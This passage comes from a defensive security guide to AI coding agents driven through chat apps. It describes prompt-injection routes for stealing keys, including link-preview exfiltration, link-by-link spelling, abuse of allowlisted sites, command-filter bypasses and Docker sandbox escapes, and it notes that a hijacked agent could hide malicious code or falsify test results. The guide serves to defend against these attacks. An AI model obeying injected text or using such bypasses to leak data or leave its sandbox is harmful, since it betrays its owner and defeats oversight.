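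The "deny instead of prompting" setting, which Anthropic added on November 6, suits a narrow job that the owner can describe in advance. The owner permits the commands the job needs, and Claude Code refuses anything else that would require approval. This gives little protection if the permissions are too broad. Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had rules such as "allow any Python command". Such rules let an agent do almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or contact other computers. Auto mode ignores these broad rules.

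A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approvals turned off. Claude Code still requires approval for a few catastrophic actions, such as deleting the owner's home directory, but a hijacked agent can do serious harm without taking any of those actions. For an agent that receives chat messages, turning approvals off makes sense only on an isolated machine with no valuable files or credentials.

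OpenClaw's default is close to this last setting, so its owners have more reason to change it. They can allow only the commands on the permitted list, or use OpenClaw's auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands that aren't on the list. That model can allow a low- or medium-risk command once, block it or refer it to a person. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* notes that the reviewer can be a stronger model than the agent, so an owner can use a cheap model for everyday work and a better one to check its riskier commands.

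## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Classifiers and approvals miss some attacks, so an owner also needs to limit the damage a successful attack can do. Suppose the owner forwards a bug report containing hostile text that takes control of the agent. The attacker wants an API key from the project's settings file. The agent can read that file, so the theft depends on whether the agent can send the key somewhere the attacker can see.

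### How data gets out

The reply tool alone is of little use to an attacker in a private chat, because only the owner receives the key, but in a group every member receives it. Tools that can write to other chats, such as OpenClaw's messaging tool, are more useful to an attacker. Invariant Labs' attack used one to send out the owner's WhatsApp chats. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) points out that software meant to detect data leaks may miss this, because it looks like normal use of WhatsApp.

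A hijacked agent can send whole files as attachments, as the flaw in WhatsApp MCP Server showed. It can attach a file without opening it, so the contents may never appear in the session transcript.

Web requests are the most flexible route for sending data out. With a shell and an internet connection, the agent can upload a file in one command. Even a tool that only reads web pages is enough, because the agent can add the key to the address it requests, and the attacker's server records that address.

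Anthropic tries to prevent this in its Claude chat app by blocking the model from opening addresses it has made up. But until July 2026, Claude could follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison describes how Ayush Paul exploited this with a website that had a link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude spelled out the user's name by following one link after another, and also revealed their home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following such links. The same trick could reveal a token of 32 hexadecimal characters in 32 page visits, with 16 links on each page.

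### Link previews

Many messaging apps fetch any link in a message to show its title and picture. An attacker can use this to get the key out through an ordinary reply:

1. The hostile text tells the agent to include a link to the attacker's server, with the key added to the end of the address.
2. The agent sends its reply to the owner.
3. The messaging platform fetches the link to make a preview.
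4. The attacker reads the key in the server's log.

A link in a message can leak secrets even if the owner never taps it. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, relayed a warning about this risk from the security researcher Johann Rehberger. In 2025, Rehberger's site, Embrace The Red, published a *Security Advisory* about Anthropic's widely used Slack server for MCP. The advisory shows Claude Code reading a source file with invisible instructions, taking secrets from a settings file and posting them to Slack inside a link. Slack's servers then sent the secrets to the attacker when they fetched the link to preview it.

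Restricting this server to a single private Slack channel doesn't make it safe to let the agent post without approval, because the link preview can send data outside Slack even though the message stays in the channel. Anthropic archived the server two days after Rehberger reported the flaw and doesn't plan to patch it, though people were still downloading it more than 14,000 times a week. Anyone who still runs it can turn off previews by setting unfurl_links and unfurl_media to false in the functions that post messages and replies.

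PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported in early 2026 that OpenClaw on Telegram had the same weakness by default. Setting linkPreview to false in the Telegram section of OpenClaw's configuration file fixes it. PromptArmor also let the public test their own combinations of agent and app. According to Intelligibberish's *Link Previews Are Leaking Your Data to AI Agents Without a Click*, OpenClaw leaked through Discord as well as Telegram, but not through WhatsApp, or through Signal when it ran in Docker. These results rely on volunteers' reports of which agents they used, so they are less reliable than a systematic comparison. Owners can test their own bridge by asking the agent to send a link to a server they control, then checking that server's log for a visit.

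A firewall on the owner's computer doesn't stop this leak, because it can detect only a normal connection to Telegram or Slack. The platform contacts the attacker from its own servers.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure. The reliable protection is to remove one of the three, and he usually favours removing external communication because that reduces the agent's usefulness the least.

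OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which uses fixed rules to limit outgoing requests. Lockdown Mode doesn't prevent prompt injection, so hostile text can still make an answer wrong.

The Rule of Two, against which Jin and colleagues measured OpenClaw, covers more kinds of harm. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels the three properties and applies the limit of two to a single session:

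- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Under the Rule of Two, an agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as human approval. The main difference from Willison's lethal trifecta is that property C also covers changing state. An agent with no way to send data out avoids the trifecta, but it could still delete the owner's project.

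A coding agent connected to a chat usually has all three properties. It reads forwarded messages, bug reports and web pages, it has access to source code and keys, and its shell can delete and upload files. An owner could remove any one of these properties, but each choice suits different work.

Untrusted input is the hardest to remove. Meta's example of a coding agent removes it by filtering everything the agent reads by author. A developer working alone could accept only typed instructions and code from people they know, but most projects also use packages written by strangers. Willison describes a package with instructions for the agent to download some files with a particular program before running the tests. If that program is malware, an ordinary request to run the tests is enough to start it.

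Removing private data works well for open-source projects, since the agent can run on a spare machine with no secrets on it. For a private project, it is usually best to remove property C by giving the agent a copy of the code and no internet connection.

Meta also allows an agent to change properties during a session. For example, it could read a library's public documentation, then permanently lose its connection before opening the private code. The connection must stay off because any hostile text from the documentation remains in the agent's context.

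### What each containment measure costs

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) sorts 543 security suggestions from Reddit discussions of OpenClaw into seven strategies, including isolation, least privilege, credential management and network restriction. These are users' recommendations, and the paper doesn't show how well they work. Each measure below blocks a different route to harm but also stops the agent from doing something useful.

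Giving the agent a separate messaging account prevents a hijacked agent from writing to friends as the owner or reading the owner's private chats. It also means the owner can't ask the agent to summarise those chats. Telegram bots already have their own accounts, while a separate WhatsApp account needs a second phone number.

Running the agent as a separate operating-system user keeps it out of the owner's home folder, as long as the file permissions are right. This is fairly easy to set up, but the agent can no longer help with documents elsewhere on the computer. The agent can still use the internet and contact any relay listening on 127.0.0.1.

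A container can restrict an agent's access to files and the network, and it normally has its own 127.0.0.1, separate from the computer's. The owner has to install the project's tools inside it, and a Linux container can't build an iPhone app. Containers also share the computer's operating-system kernel, so an attacker could use a kernel flaw to escape. A virtual machine gives stronger separation but uses more memory.

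Secrets are safest if the agent never has them. A credential proxy can add a key to outgoing requests, which prevents the agent from copying the key but not from misusing it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. If the proxy lets the agent delete a database, hostile text can still cause the agent to delete it. Willison therefore advises using keys for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. An agent restricted to these keys can't deploy software or investigate a fault that appears only with live data.

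An allowlist of network destinations lets the agent contact only approved sites. The difficulty is that an attacker may be able to receive data at an approved site. Willison has collected several examples:

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own servers. PromptArmor showed that hostile text could make it upload the owner's files there under the attacker's API key.
- The default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included Webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read what arrives.
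- The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from Google's document site. Attackers could collect emails there through a Google Form.

A destination is unsafe for an agent with a shell if a stranger could open an account there and read what the agent sends. GitHub and Telegram are both unsafe for this reason. A hijacked agent could use the token of the attacker's own bot to send files through Telegram's bot interface. It's safer to let the bridge contact Telegram and give the container that runs the agent's commands no network connection. The agent then can't install packages unless the owner provides a local copy of the package repository that only allows downloads.

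Restricting replies to the originating chat stops the agent from sending stolen data to an attacker's account, but it also means the owner can't ask the agent to send results to a colleague. The protection also depends on how the app handles incoming messages. In May 2026, Willison reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and that opening one of those emails could load an outside image and leak data through the image's URL.

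Separate sessions for each sender keep one person's messages out of another's context, but colleagues can no longer continue each other's conversations. They can still affect each other through shared resources such as files, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw prompt injection risks can turn AI agents into data exfiltration tools*.

OpenClaw sessions can also send each other messages. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a flaw in which the receiving session treated such a message as if a user had typed it. An attacker who took over one session could therefore send commands to others. OpenClaw now labels these messages and keeps them out of long-term memory, but the label works only if the model follows it. Owners who rely on separate sessions should turn off messages between them.

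### Failures in OpenClaw's command filter and sandbox

OpenClaw can limit the agent to a list of permitted commands. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 77 of OpenClaw's 470 advisories to the part that enforces such limits. They examine three bypasses of these limits that the developers fixed within three days in February 2026.

- A shell joins two lines when the first ends in a backslash. OpenClaw's filter read the line break differently, so an attacker could hide a second command there.
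- BusyBox is a single program that contains many smaller ones, including a shell. If the owner chose to always allow one shell command run through it, OpenClaw permitted BusyBox itself, so later shell commands needed no approval.
- OpenClaw banned a risky option of the sorting program by its full name. The program also accepts shortened option names, which the filter let through.

All three worked because OpenClaw checked the text of a command, but the command's effect depends on how the shell and the program interpret it, so blocking one spelling leaves others that do the same thing. The commercial bug-fixing assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. It had a list of permitted commands and a check for dangerous options, but two ordinary text and file tools on the list could start other programs through less familiar features. A command filter is useful against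 accidents and simple attacks, but it shouldn't be the only barrier between hostile text and the owner's files.

OpenClaw's Docker sandbox had 39 advisories, two of them critical. In one flaw, OpenClaw passed its container settings to Docker without checking them. Someone who could change those settings could give the container access to the socket that programs use to control Docker. The agent could then start a new container with access to the whole computer. Another setting removed the separation between the container's network and the computer's.

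The developers added a check that refuses to share the control socket, several system folders or any of their parent folders with the container. The version that Suwansathit and colleagues reproduce doesn't block ordinary home folders under /home, so an owner could still share one by mistake. The agent should not be able to edit the container settings.

Shan and colleagues report that OpenClaw stopped only 17% of sandbox escapes on average. Their sandbox was a folder that the agent was supposed to stay in, and nothing in the baseline test blocked it from leaving. The test therefore measured whether the model would refuse, and the result is little evidence about Docker. After they added pattern checks and human approval, the overall defence rate ranged from 19% to 92%, depending on the model, so the extra layer can still leave a weak model exposed.

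A container that an agent cannot break out of may still offer little protection if its owner has not restricted its network access. Eykholt and colleagues were able to open a connection from the bug-fixing assistant's container to their own server because nothing limited outgoing traffic. The container could also reach cloud storage that held copies of other customers' repositories. On another commercial platform, they found that the container held internal service addresses and files left over from earlier sessions. An owner should therefore restrict the container's network access, keep secrets out of it and delete it after use.

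### Separating reading from acting

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, is meant to keep hostile text from determining the agent's actions. It uses two models, following an idea Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools.

Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the newest bug report. The privileged model writes a plan with three steps: fetch the report, have the quarantined model summarise it, and send the summary to the owner. A separate program, the interpreter, carries out those steps. If the report contains an instruction to upload the settings file, the privileged model never receives it and the plan has no upload step, although the attacker can still make the summary false.

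A fixed plan doesn't protect the data that passes through it. If the owner asks the agent to email a log to whoever reported the bug, the address comes from the report, and an attacker can supply their own. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL handles this by labelling each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against the owner's policy, which could forbid sending private files to an address from an untrusted source.

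*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a new action. Unlike a trained model's resistance, this guarantee holds however persuasive the hostile text is. But it relies on the interpreter, which has a known gap. If an untrusted value decides which branch runs, a variable set in that branch can keep its "trusted" label.

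Such limits make an agent less flexible. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. With CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, referring to results on AgentDojo, an older set of single-agent tasks.

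Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any results. This makes CaMeL an awkward fit for debugging, where an agent has to read a failing test's error before deciding what to change, and the error may contain text written by a stranger. CaMeL is probably better suited to sorting an inbox.

In 949 attacked tasks per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 had no failures and Fable 5 failed in only 1.5% of cases, so the attacks were too weak to show how much CaMeL adds to a strong model. For such a model, CaMeL's value is its security guarantee, which should also hold against an attacker who keeps revising the attack text.

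Three successors appeared in the second half of 2026, each addressing a different limitation.

**Multi-CaMeL** deals with agents that give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Hostile text in the applicant database passed through two agents as data, but the third received it as part of its instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. OpenClaw's flaw with messages between sessions had the same cause. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction built from a tool's output. In the researchers' tests, no attacks succeeded, and the share of tasks completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

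**CaMeLoT** checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a simplified map of possible steps and tests the map against rules such as "never message a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source". If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the path to the privileged model, which can rewrite the plan. Checking the plan first avoids stopping halfway through a job, but CaMeLoT can reject some safe plans because the map is simplified.

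**APPA**, which Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe, works with an ordinary agent that decides each step as it goes. It gives the agent's context a label with two parts, the set of people who may read it (R) and its level of trust (t). When the agent reads something new, the labels combine:

(R₁, t₁) + (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, the lower of t₁ and t₂)

For example, private code might have the label (owner only, trusted) and a web page the label (everyone, suspicious). After reading both, the agent has the label (owner only, suspicious), so it can't send the contents to anyone else or use a tool that requires trusted input. Since these labels only become stricter, an agent that reads one web page could lose access to such tools for the rest of the session.

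APPA avoids this by having a temporary copy of the agent read the page. The copy can return only an answer in a fixed form, such as "yes", "no" or "unclear", and APPA then discards the copy. Hostile text can make the copy choose the wrong answer, but instructions in that text can't reach the original agent. Kravchenko and colleagues report that agents using APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. If those runs were a fair sample of real attacks, the true rate of successful attacks would probably be below about 0.23%. A determined attacker might succeed more often than the test attacks did.

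An owner can apply APPA's idea without installing APPA. One agent with no tools reads the bug reports and answers fixed questions, such as which file each report concerns. The coding agent receives only those answers.

### A configuration for test results and small fixes

For example, a developer might use OpenClaw with a Telegram bot to run tests and request small fixes from a phone for a single private project. The settings below let the agent edit and test code but remove nearly every way for it to send data out or affect anything else.

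| Setting | What it prevents | What work it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The bot accepts only the owner's numeric ID, in a private chat | Orders from other accounts; messages sent as the owner | Shared use with colleagues; summaries of the owner's own chats |
| OpenClaw runs under its own user account | Access to the owner's home folder, browser data and SSH keys | Tasks that need the owner's other files |
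| Commands run in a container that holds only a copy of the project | Damage to the original project or the rest of the computer | Work across several projects; builds that need macOS or Windows |
| The container has no network connection | Uploads by the agent or by a malicious package | Installing packages; tests that call live services |
| Web, browser and cross-chat messaging tools are off | Data sent in web addresses or to other chats | Looking up documentation; sending results to a colleague |
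| Telegram link previews are off | Data sent out by a preview | Preview titles and pictures |
| The project copy has invented test data and no password for publishing code | Theft of live keys; publication of hostile code | Deploying or publishing a fix by phone |
| Each task starts a new session | Hostile text in one conversation affecting the next | Long conversations that build on earlier tasks |

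On Linux, an account that can control Docker can usually take over the whole computer, so the owner should use Docker's rootless mode, which removes that power. OpenClaw's runtime handles file reads itself, so a container around the shell may not restrict them. The owner should therefore also limit the file tools to the project copy.

The developer installs the project's packages at the computer before leaving. From the train, they send "run the tests", and the agent reports that one has failed. They ask for a fix, and the agent edits the copy, runs the tests again and replies with a short description of the change. Back at the computer, the developer reads every changed line, copies the change into the real project and publishes it.

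That review is essential because a hijacked agent could hide malicious code in a fix. The developer should read the changes before running any of the new code, including the tests, outside the container. Git's fetch command is a good way to copy the work out of the container because it doesn't copy hooks, which are scripts that Git can run automatically.

Under the Rule of Two, this agent still has properties A and B. It may read hostile text in a forwarded message or a package's error output, and it can read the private code. Property C is now limited to replies to the owner and changes to a disposable copy. The agent can still report false test results or put source code in a link that would leak the code if the owner tapped it, so the owner shouldn't open links in its replies. Hostile text could also survive into a new session if the agent saves it in OpenClaw's memory or instruction files,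 which is a reason to make those files read-only.

Before relying on the setup, the owner should test it by asking the agent to open an outside website from the shell, read a file in the owner's home folder, and message another chat. All three should fail even when the agent tries its best.

Most people will want to relax the network setting, usually to install a package. The owner can install packages at the computer instead, or use a local download-only package collection. Publishing fixes by phone is riskier. If the owner needs to do so, a credential that can only propose changes to this one project is much safer than their own GitHub login, and someone should still review each change before merging it into the main code.
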